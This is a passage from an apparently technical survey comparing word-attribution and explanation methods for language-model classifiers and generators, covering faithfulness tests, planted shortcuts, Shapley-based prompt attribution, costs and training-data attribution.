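To evaluate scores instead of marked words, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as the rationale in turn and average the results. They also measure how well the scores agree with the words that people marked. The results for film reviews, all from the same classifier built on BERT, were as follows:

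| Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Each column ranks the three methods differently. LIME did best on both removal tests but barely beat random numbers at matching people's choices. Attention matched people's choices best but came last on comprehensiveness, so a developer who picked the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would have picked the least comprehensive one. The removal tests may favour LIME somewhat, because its scores also come from removing words.

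An earlier experiment had already shown that meaningless text can score well on sufficiency. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only a word or two remained. People couldn't work out the answer from these words, but the model was still highly confident, so they get an excellent sufficiency value. Yet they often weren't the words that had scored highest in the full text, so a word's importance can change a great deal as others are deleted. The question-answering example in which a model kept its answer to a meaningless question comes from this work.

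Feng and colleagues used networks that predate BERT, but every removal test has to cope with the unnatural text that deletions leave behind.

### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a reason that they know in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to real texts and set the labels to match. They used three kinds of rule:

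- One token determines the label by itself.
- One token determines the label, but only if a certain other token is also present.
- When two particular tokens both appear, their order determines the label, and neither means anything by itself.

These examples made each training set 20% larger. The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rule. Models trained on the altered data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing planted tokens, while models trained on the original data correctly labelled only half. The planted tokens therefore had to be the main reason for the label, so a faithful method should rank them first.

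The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for a BERT classifier on short film reviews. A value of 1 is perfect.

| Method | One token | Token with a companion | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
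| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The simplest method did best. It scores each token by the length of the gradient for that token's vector, without multiplying the gradient by the input. This score is never negative, so it can't show which label a word supports. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method with better mathematical properties, missed the single planted token about 70% of the time with a zero baseline.

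The ranking of methods changed with the type of network. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, gradient times input found the single token every time. Gradient length found it 95% of the time, but found only about half of the tokens under the two more complicated rules. Both models are small classifiers, so a method that works on one small classifier may fail on another.

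Settings also mattered. For a single planted token in comments labelled toxic or harmless, LIME's value rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. This supports the premise about compute, because a model that takes little compute to run allows more samples and better scores. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline depended on a setting that most users would probably overlook. Its value on the same task was 0.69 when it explained the logit and 0.27 when it explained the probability.

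Real shortcuts are usually harder to find than these because they consist of ordinary words, which may sometimes be good evidence, and they don't always determine the label. Even a method with a perfect score may not show how a shortcut works. For example, when the order of two tokens decides the label, both tokens appear in texts with either label. A method that highlights both is scored as fully correct, but a developer can't tell from the highlights that their order matters.

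### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work mostly confirms that the choice of test determines which method looks best. Despite its title, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) studies a small classifier. It compares three methods on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout often gave high scores to punctuation and BERT's special first token, and SHAP's scores varied between runs.

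Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients is the most reliable of the three methods for practical use. But Kancharla judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which is closer to judging plausibility, and includes no removal test. Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients often missed a planted token, so sensible-looking highlights on a few film reviews aren't enough to establish that the method is faithful.

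Mihaila trained a small network to predict which tokens people would mark as important, using 24 attention weights per token from BERT's last layer. Mihaila trained it on two of three tasks (sentiment, hate speech and grammar) at a time and tested it on the third. On all three, it matched human choices better than 12 standard methods. On hate speech, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed words and wrongly marked ones, was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best standard method.

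On the grammar task, all 12 standard methods scored below random marking. Ungrammaticality is often hard to pin on one word, since the fault may be that a word is missing or that two words don't fit together. The comparison is also weak evidence about faithfulness. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the better standard for high-stakes uses, but Jacovi and Goldberg considered plausible, unfaithful explanations most dangerous in those uses. A network that learns to highlight what people find important may do so even when BERT relied on something else. For the sentiment and grammar tasks, the training highlights also came from a language model rather than from people.

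*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, June 2026) tested faithfulness more directly. The classifier it examined, a fine-tuned version of BioLinkBERT (a BERT-style model for biomedical text), judges whether a clinical study used rigorous methods. The paper used SHAP, integrated gradients and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the classifier's predictions for 200 studies.

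GPT-4o worked as a perturbation method. It first received the classifier's output with each token masked in turn. Over ten more rounds, it chose combinations of tokens to mask and received the new predictions. It then scored every token. The researchers tested all the scores by masking tokens in order of importance and averaging the change in the classifier's probability.

The average change was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but only 0.025 to 0.029 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o also cost about a dollar per study. It had more data than SHAP, which needed only 86 altered inputs for a 512-token text, so the problem was apparently in turning the results into scores. The experiment tested one older model with one procedure, and a current model might do better, particularly if it could write a program to calculate the scores.

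SHAP and integrated gradients both gave high importance to words about study design, such as "randomly", "blind" and "pilot", which fits the criteria human reviewers use. However, the correlation between the two methods' scores for individual tokens was only 0.367. Two methods can do equally well on a removal test and still give noticeably different explanations of the same prediction.

The baseline may account for part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a blank text as the baseline for integrated gradients. The classifier gave that text an 11.7% probability of being a rigorous study, while about 41.5% of the studies in the sample were rigorous. The scores therefore show why the classifier rates a paper above a text it would reject, which may exaggerate the effect of words in the paper's favour.

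### When the reason is a relation between two sentences

Sentiment classification is an easy case for word scores because many words are positive or negative by themselves. A classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another is harder to explain. For example, "The men are sleeping" follows from "The men are asleep", while "The men are awake" contradicts it. Good word scores would highlight "asleep" and "sleeping" in the first case, and "asleep" and "awake" in the second. The reader has to recognize that the first two words mean the same and the other two are opposites. People do this so easily that they may assume the classifier also recognized it.

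Some sentence pairs have no suitable words to highlight. "The cat chased the dog" doesn't follow from "The dog chased the cat", although both sentences contain the same words. The label depends on who chased whom, and a separate score for each word can't express that.

People who mark rationales by hand have the same difficulty. One of the datasets in ERASER, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences with the important words marked. When the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could mark words only in the second. Such pairs get their label because the first sentence lacks some information, and annotators can't highlight words that aren't there.

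Word scores can still do well on removal tests here. On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, more than twice its value for film reviews. Deleting "awake" probably does change the prediction, so the test correctly identifies the word as important, but it doesn't check whether the explanation shows how "awake" and "asleep" are related. Attention did poorly even on a removal test. When DeYoung and colleagues kept only the words with the most attention, the probability of the predicted label fell by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for randomly chosen words.

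The experiments with explanation regularisation point to the same gap. When Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier on e-SNLI with the words that people had marked, its F1 score on unfamiliar sentence pairs rose from 46.2 to 55.3. They also used an existing test set of sentence pairs with slightly altered versions, where a change might turn "one dog" into "three dogs". The classifier was right about both the original and every altered version 16.8% of the time without the marked words and 16.2% with them. In a similar test on film reviews, the best-performing penalty for sentiment raised this figure from 73.9% to 81.5%. Knowing which words matter seems to help much less when the label depends on how those words relate to each other.

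Word scores are more useful for detecting a classifier that ignores the relation between the two sentences. Bastings and colleagues mention that classifiers for this task tend to rely too much on negation as a sign of contradiction. If a faithful method puts nearly all the weight on "not" and almost none on the first sentence, a developer has good reason to suspect this shortcut.

Other shortcuts don't show up in word scores. A classifier might conclude that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the two share most of their words. It would get the dog and cat example wrong, but highlights on "dog", "chased" and "cat" would look reasonable. Even a small model, such as a BERT with 110 million parameters, can learn this shortcut. A developer could find it without word scores by swapping the roles in many such pairs and checking the labels.

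## Word scores when the output is text: what is scored, in what units and at what cost

Word scores miss relations between words even when they explain a small classifier, so model size doesn't cause this problem. To find out what size does change, one can give a large model a small classifier's task. If it labels a sentence from a film review with only "positive" or "negative", its output has the same form as BERT's.

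### A large model asked for one label

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, ran LIME and KernelSHAP on 12 prompted models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion. For each text they ran the model on 1,000 altered copies and fitted a surrogate, the simple model whose slopes serve as word scores. They then measured how often the surrogate gave altered texts the same label as the language model did. These are the results for LIME on three of the models:

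| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 91.3% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.7% | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Real or fake news | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Full film reviews | 75.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

The surrogates imitate GPT-4o about as well as they imitate the two Qwen models, although GPT-4o is presumably much larger (OpenAI hasn't published its size). This is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' argument that large models are too complex for simple surrogates, at least near a single input. Agreement depends more on the text than on the model. For GPT-4o, it falls by 13 percentage points from single sentences to full reviews, although the question is the same for both.

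Agreement on labels is a lenient test, because a surrogate can predict the right label from the wrong words, especially if most altered texts keep their original label. All 12 models were prompted, so the experiment compares larger prompted models with smaller ones. It doesn't provide the comparison between prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers that Zhao and colleagues found missing.

### Why this word and not another

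A model that writes text chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, and each choice settles several things at once. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary token scores usually put the most weight on the last word, here "from". This is partly right, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so rules out most of the vocabulary. But "from" fits "crying" and "walking" just as well, and someone who asks why the model wrote "barking" probably isn't asking about grammar.

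Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between two possible outputs. For gradient times input, the score becomes

$$\phi_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$, $q$ is the model's output for a candidate next token, $y_t$ is the predicted token, and $y_f$ is the foil, the token compared with it. The same idea works for leave-one-out. Suppose deleting "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 6 each, while deleting "dog" lowers them by 3 and 0.5. "From" matters more to "barking" alone, but its contrastive score is 6 − 6 = 0, while "dog" gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. In the real example, "dog" made GPT-2 favour "barking" over "crying", and "stop" made it favour "barking" over "walking".

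To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar decides between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" instead of "herself". They ranked the input tokens by score and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the deciding token, so a perfect result is 1. On GPT-2, ordinary gradient times input got 0.58, the same as random scores, and the contrastive version got 0.64. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the contrastive version of leave-one-out got 0.71, up from 0.64 for the ordinary version. When GPT-2 gave the wrong word a higher probability, neither ordinary nor contrastive explanations were clearly better.

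They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary leave-one-out scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. They called 46.5% of the ordinary explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations seem to answer the question people have in mind, but they made the model only slightly easier to predict.

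Someone also has to choose the foil. For a 300-token answer, they would need a foil for each token they ask about, or a complete alternative answer.

### Turning a whole answer into a number

Most people want an explanation of an answer and not of one token in it. Since attribution methods can only explain a number, they first need a way to get one from a text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start from the probability of the entire answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a system called MExGen that offers several options. If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen can use the average log probability of the original answer:

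$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

Here $x$ is an altered prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the original answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens. The formula measures how likely the original answer would be if, say, a paragraph were missing from the prompt, and the model generates no new text. When $\ell=1$, it gives the log probability of a single token, so a classifier's label can be treated as a one-token answer.

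With longer answers, however, the score can understate how much part of the input matters. Suppose an assistant reads a lease and tells the tenant, in 300 tokens, that they can leave with two months' notice. Removing the notice clause might lower the log probability of "two" by 3. If nothing else changes, the average falls by only 0.01, and small changes in the other 299 tokens could easily hide that. If the answer later repeats "two months", the repetition stays likely even without the clause, because the formula leaves the first mention in place and the model can copy it.

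When a provider returns only text, MExGen has the model answer each altered prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original answer. One option compares embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. Another uses a second model to judge whether one answer follows from the other. These options can give different results for the same change. The embeddings of "two months' notice" and "three months' notice" may be nearly identical, although the difference could cost the tenant a month's rent.

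Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarizing and on answering questions about a given text, using models with 306 million to 20 billion parameters. For some models and tasks, text-only measures gave much the same scores as log probabilities, so they can be useful with closed models that don't provide log probabilities. However, people saw differences in faithfulness between some versions of MExGen that had scored similarly on automatic tests. In the published version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than the available alternatives, including explanations that language models wrote themselves.

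### When the same prompt gives different answers

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same altered prompt can give a different answer each time. Shapley values assume that this doesn't happen. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which of their guarantees survive. For a prompt with two parts, A and B, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]$$

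$$\phi_B=\tfrac12\big[v(B)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(AB)-v(A)\big]$$

where $v$ could be the similarity between the new answer and the original one. Adding the two lines cancels $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ and leaves $v(AB)-v(\emptyset)$, so the scores sum to the total change. But suppose a program runs the model again each time a value appears, and gets 0.6 for $v(A)$ in the first line and 0.8 in the second. These no longer cancel, and the sum is off by 0.1.

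Naudot and colleagues prove that two other guarantees still hold. Parts with the same observed effects get the same score, and a part with no observed effect gets zero. The second guarantee seldom applies to irrelevant parts, because random variation in the answers usually makes them appear to have some effect.

A program can restore the exact sum by storing the first result for each combination of parts and reusing it. This also reduces the number of runs for ten parts from about 10,000 to 1,024. However, the explanation then relies on one random answer per combination, which can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers per combination reduces the noise, but the sum still won't be exact.

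A shortcut that needs fewer runs is to compute Shapley values only within a sliding window of neighbouring parts, which takes 64 runs for ten parts and a window of three. The scores no longer have the exact sum that full Shapley values guarantee, and equivalent parts can get different scores. Naudot and colleagues tried these variants with GPT-4.1 mini on lists of symptoms. Across lists of different lengths, the sliding window matched the full calculation more consistently than leave-one-out did, but this comparison doesn't measure how faithful the full calculation is.

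This problem doesn't depend on model size, so a decoder with 150 million parameters also has it when it picks its words at random. MExGen's log probability avoids the problem at any model size because it evaluates a fixed answer instead of a newly generated one.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also use the probability of a fixed answer, and they address the old difficulty of what to put in place of a missing token. Their method averages over everything that could have stood there. The score of prompt token $i$ is

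$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_w P(w\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})}$$

Here $r$ is the answer, $p$ is the prompt, $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without its token at position $i$, and $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in that position. The weight $P(w\mid p_{-i})$ is the model's probability for $w$ given the rest of the prompt, so unnatural replacements hardly count. Bayes' rule gives this weight from ordinary next-token predictions.

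A token gets a negative score if other plausible tokens in its place would have made the answer more likely. In one test, a Llama model with about a billion parameters gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The prompt started with the heading "Passage", and the second half of that word, "age", got a negative score. When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

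Taken literally, the formula requires running the model once for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt would require a million runs. The formula also uses the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which are easy to get only when the model runs on one's own hardware. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how practical it would be for a large model.

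### Sentences, passages and chosen segments

A prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens form 600,000 pairs, and each pair could have its own score. Scoring each prompt token once for the whole answer reduces this to 2,000 scores, which is still too many to read. Dividing the prompt into 20 passages and scoring those instead reduces it to 20 scores.

MExGen works from large units to small ones, for example by scoring sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME limits runs to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten per unit, whereas standard LIME uses thousands of runs whatever the length of the text. It also removes only a few units at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, point out that splitting only the highest-scoring sentences can miss important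 words in the others.

ContextCite fits a linear surrogate with one weight per sentence. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many model runs this takes. In one task, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters looked up a value in a list of about 5,000 tokens. ContextCite found the right source 82.8% of the time with 8 runs and every time with 64. On questions about Wikipedia pages, its F1 score rose from 0.329 with 8 runs to 0.405 with 64, but only to 0.412 with 256. A few dozen runs can therefore be enough to score sentences, presumably because most answers depend on only a few of them.

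Boyle and colleagues let users choose the units. In their example, GPT-4o mini correctly decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the sentence about steak tartare, the restaurant's signature and only dish, as influential. To find out whether it mattered that this was the only dish, the user made separate segments of the phrase about the tartare and the phrase about the only dish. Both had a strong influence. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned correctly, but the scores show only that both facts affected the answer, not that the model combined them in the right way.

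In an evaluation of CafGa, ten people used it to make explanations, and four experts compared some of these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The test may favour CafGa, because people tend to isolate the phrases they already think are important, and other people will probably find those phrases sensible too. But CafGa also shows users a deletion test alongside the scores, which gives them some protection against fooling themselves.

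FeatureSHAP, a tool for programmers presented in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), splits prompts into meaningful parts, such as the task description or a block of code. If it groups 200 tokens into 8 parts, exact Shapley values require 256 combinations instead of $2^{200}$, which is far too many to compute.

They tested it by adding a nonsensical sentence to each prompt, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same, so the sentence should score close to zero. The scores for each prompt add up to 1, and the added sentence averaged between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. The models included versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the results didn't get worse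 with size. For summaries of code, the average was 0.049 on the smallest version and 0.017 on the largest.

This test is easy for a method that works by removing parts of the prompt, because the researchers had selected cases where removing the added sentence from the full prompt changed nothing. It also doesn't check whether the important parts get the right scores. In a harder version, the added text came from another prompt in the same dataset. GPT-5 mini, which guessed the scores from the prompt and output alone, then did almost as well as FeatureSHAP, and equally well on some models. So this test can barely distinguish measuring a model's behaviour from making a sensible guess about it.

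Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But to rate faithfulness, participants were asked whether the highlighted parts were also the ones they considered most important, which measures plausibility. Nobody rated token scores for the same prompts, so the survey can't show that larger units are better. One participant worried about accepting code that did the highlighted things well while overlooking the rest.

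### Tracing a single number or name

Sometimes a sentence is too large a unit. The tenant may trust most of the answer and want to check only the word "two", and a doctor may want to check one dose in a long recommendation. Xiao and colleagues designed TokenShapley for such cases.

TokenShapley leaves the prompt intact. For every token in the source text, it stores an embedding of the words before that token in the sentence. To explain "two" in the answer, it finds the stored passages most similar to the words leading up to "two". A simple classifier predicts the next token from these neighbours, and each neighbour gets a Shapley value for its contribution to predicting "two". Exact Shapley values for this kind of classifier don't require exponentially many runs. If the classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the source.

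These scores are exact for the simple classifier, but the language model may have worked differently. They show where the same token appears in a similar context, so they can't show whether the model used that passage or wrote "two" because it is common in leases. This doesn't matter to the tenant, but a developer who wants to know why the model wrote "two" can't find out from this method. The method also requires an exact match, so it may miss a source with the wording "sixty days".

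On two datasets in which people had marked the source of particular words, TokenShapley found the right passage in 91% to 93% of cases on the first and 82% to 85% on the second. Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 23% over the best earlier methods, but they measured much lower accuracy for one rival method than its developers had published. Compared with the published figures, TokenShapley's advantage is about 2 percentage points on the first dataset and 7 on the second.

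### What the runs cost

Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o's price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One run with a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer therefore costs

$$2{,}000\times\frac{\$2.50}{1{,}000{,}000}+300\times\frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$0.005+\$0.003=\$0.008$$

LIME with 1,000 altered prompts then costs about $8 per explanation. Leaving out each of 20 passages in turn costs about $0.16, and ContextCite's 64 runs would cost about $0.51. (The real figures are slightly lower, because the altered prompts are shorter.) The same calculation for other models in their price list gives:

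| Model | Parameters | 1,000 altered prompts | 20 passages, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | $8.00 | $0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | $2.02 | $0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | $1.62 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 685 billion | $0.87 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | $0.48 | $0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | $0.18 | less than $0.01 |

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to the price of an explanation. DeepSeek V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but costs less than half as much, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Commercial prices also depend on competition and hardware.

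Running a small classifier on one's own computer is still far cheaper than any of these, because the only expense is electricity. With GPT-4o, the 5,000 samples that Leemann and colleagues used per explanation would cost $40 for the example above.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have different prices, but the totals scale with the price. Output length can matter more. Naudot and colleagues note that attribution becomes harder to afford when models write out long reasoning before answering. If GPT-4o charged its usual output price for 5,000 tokens of reasoning per run, 1,000 runs would cost $58 instead of $8, and leaving out each of 20 passages in turn would cost $1.16. When a provider allows a fixed answer to be scored, as MExGen does with log probability, the model doesn't have to write an answer for each altered prompt, which reduces the cost.

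Some settings also multiply the number of runs. CafGa requests ten responses for each altered prompt to estimate how often the answer is yes or no. The standard software it uses allows up to 2,088 altered prompts for 20 segments, or 20,880 responses for one explanation. CafGa's interactive version therefore limits the number of prompts to what it can process in a reasonable time.

Whether $8 is too much depends on what the explanation is for. It is a trivial amount for explaining a disputed medical or legal answer. But Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants to save money by removing unnecessary examples from a prompt. Explaining 50 test cases with 1,000 runs each takes 50,000 runs and costs over $100, which may be more than the shorter prompt would save.

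### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Liu and colleagues propose running the altered prompts on a small model and using the result to explain the large one. They use two checks to decide when this is acceptable. First, they test on up to 50 inputs from the task whether the small model's explanations predict the large model's behaviour at least 90% as well as the large model's own explanations do. Second, both models must give the same answer to each new input. If the answers differ, the program runs all the altered prompts on the large model instead.

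On film-review sentences, a surrogate built from Qwen 2.5 7B matched GPT-4o's labels on 89.6% of altered texts, against 91.7% for a surrogate built from GPT-4o itself. On exam questions, the rates were 80.8% and 88.0%. The "over 90% fidelity" that Liu and colleagues report is the ratio of two such rates, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the word scores are correct.

They also report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, counting small models run on one's own hardware as free. At the small models' listed prices, the best choice for each task saved about 87% on average. The savings varied by task. The cost of explanations for exam questions fell only by a factor of 3.4 to 5.6, presumably because the small models often disagreed with GPT-4o and the program had to fall back on the expensive method.

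The borrowed explanations worked well in practice. Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with a small model's scores and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random deletions. They also removed the least important examples from prompts for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. For questions about how everyday situations continue, they could remove 70.1% of the examples using a small model's scores, 75.5% using GPT-4o's own and 58.8% at random.

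These results are also some of the best evidence that attribution is useful on a large prompted model, because they measure what happens when someone acts on the scores. But the scores were for whole examples, so the results show little about scores for single words.

Checking that two models agree on an input can't rule out that they gave the same answer for different reasons. The first check compares their behaviour on altered texts, but only on average. Both checks would probably miss a shortcut that only GPT-4o has learned and that affects one review in a hundred, and the small model's explanation wouldn't show it. People also tend to ask for an explanation when an answer surprises them. If the small model gives the answer they expected, the two models disagree, so surprising answers often still have to be explained with the large model at full price. Liu and colleagues themselves expect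 small models to be less suitable stand-ins on tasks that require very strong reasoning.

### With access to the weights

Someone with access to the model's weights may not need to alter the prompt. One forward and one backward pass can give gradient-based scores for all 2,000 prompt tokens, for the answer as a whole. Scoring them separately for each of the 300 answer tokens takes about 300 backward passes and covers all 600,000 pairs. Methods that change one prompt token at a time would need 2,000 runs to score the same pairs. Yin and Neubig used gradients to compute 800 million contrastive explanations for GPT-2, which took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors, including the time to group similar explanations. They left out the version that deletes tokens because it was too slow.

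These methods have the weaknesses described earlier, including misleading slopes, and a very large model needs expensive hardware even for one pass. But the computation they need grows roughly in line with that of an ordinary answer. They can't be used on GPT-4o because its weights are private, not because of its size.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that methods with heavy computation quickly become infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters. That is no longer true for a single explanation. DeepSeek V3 has hundreds of billions of parameters, and 1,000 runs cost 87 cents in the example. Exact Shapley values over single tokens are still infeasible, but they are infeasible on a small classifier too.

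Explaining every answer from a large model is expensive. At GPT-4o's prices, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day would pay about $80 for them. Explaining each answer by leaving out 20 passages, one at a time, would add about $1,600 a day. A small classifier would also need 20 extra runs per text, but those would cost almost nothing. If the service explained only the answers that users disputed, and they disputed 1% of them, the explanations would cost about $16 a day.

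## When the reasons are not in the prompt: memory, reasoning steps and explanations the model writes

Word scores can be of little use if the reason for an answer isn't in the words they score, and more computing power wouldn't fix this. This worry is behind Zhao and colleagues' first objection to the older methods, which is that prompted models rely on reasoning, so explanations of single examples mean much less. A prompted model may recall a fact from training, pick up a task from examples in the prompt, or work through steps that it writes itself, and word scores miss something different in each case.

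### A fact from the training data

Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is" and the model continues with "Canberra". Deleting "capital" or "Australia" would change the continuation, so both words get high scores, which correctly show what triggered the answer. Someone who asks why the model wrote "Canberra" may also want to know where it learned that fact, which the prompt can't show.

Word scores for a small classifier have the same gap. If "superb" makes a review positive, the scores don't show how the classifier learned that "superb" is praise, but readers don't notice because they already know the word. The gap matters only when readers are asking about the learned link itself. That can happen with a small model too, since BERT learned by filling in hidden words and can also try to complete this sentence.

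Training-data attribution looks for the training texts that influenced an output. The direct test is to remove a text, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes a full training run for every text. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in reverse. They assume that the texts which most influenced an output are also the ones that further training on that output would affect most. Their method, DABGO, takes a sentence $\hat{x}$ that the model generated and makes two copies of the model. One copy gets ten training steps that make the sentence more likely, and the other gets ten that make it less likely. The influence of a training text $x_i$ is then

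$$I(x_i;\hat{x})=\big|\,\ell(x_i,\theta_-)-\ell(x_i,\theta_+)\,\big|$$

where $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights of the first and second copy, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. An encyclopedia entry on Canberra would probably have a noticeably different loss under the two copies, while one on volcanoes would hardly differ.

Berdoz and colleagues tried this on two small GPT-2-style models they had trained, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literature. To check a ranking, they trained the original model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence changed. On Wikipedia, DABGO's top 20 texts changed the probability by 77%, compared with 68% for texts from an ordinary keyword search and 9% for random texts. With only the top text, the keyword search did better. On literature, where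 influence is more a matter of style, DABGO's 20 texts changed the probability by 471% and the keyword search's by 104%. They also retrained the literature model without the top-ranked texts for four sentences, and its loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed the texts other methods had picked.

For a plain fact, searching the training data for the key words works nearly as well as DABGO. Both approaches require the training data, which outsiders usually don't have. DABGO must also run both copies of the model over the whole training set for each sentence it explains. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, this would take a sizeable fraction of the compute used in training. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the result doesn't show whether a text made the sentence more or less likely. A user who only wants to check that the capital is Canberra would do better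 to look it up in a reference work.

### A task learned from examples in the prompt

A prompt might contain four film reviews with the labels reversed, so that praise is "negative" and complaints are "positive", followed by "A superb film". The 2023 label-swapping study found that large models tend to follow the reversed labels and small ones mostly don't. The small model's answer therefore comes from the word "superb" and what the model learned about it in training, while much of the reason for the large model's answer is in the prompt's four examples.

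The comparison of token scores in GPT-2 and InstructGPT is consistent with this, but it can't isolate the effect of size because OpenAI also trained InstructGPT to follow instructions.

The scores would still not reveal the rule. If someone deletes one of the four reviews, the other three show the same reversal and the answer probably stays "negative". Leave-one-out would therefore score each review close to zero, although together they determine the answer. Shapley values would divide the credit better, because they also consider prompts with most of the examples missing, but they would show only that the examples mattered. A user could learn more by restoring the usual labels and running the model again. The result would also be a meaningful explanation of a single example. Liu and colleagues used scores to find harmful examples in GPT-4o's prompts, and those scores were also useful because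 they treated each example as a unit.

### Carrying influence back through the model's own words

The third case is harder because the model adds to its own input. Suppose a prompt says that a shop sells pens in boxes of 12, Mia buys 3 boxes, and she gives away 6 pens. When asked how many are left, the model writes "3 boxes hold 36 pens" and then "36 minus 6 leaves 30". If we score only the prompt's direct influence on the model's last sentence, the 6 pens will look important but the boxes may not, because the boxes affect that sentence through the number 36.

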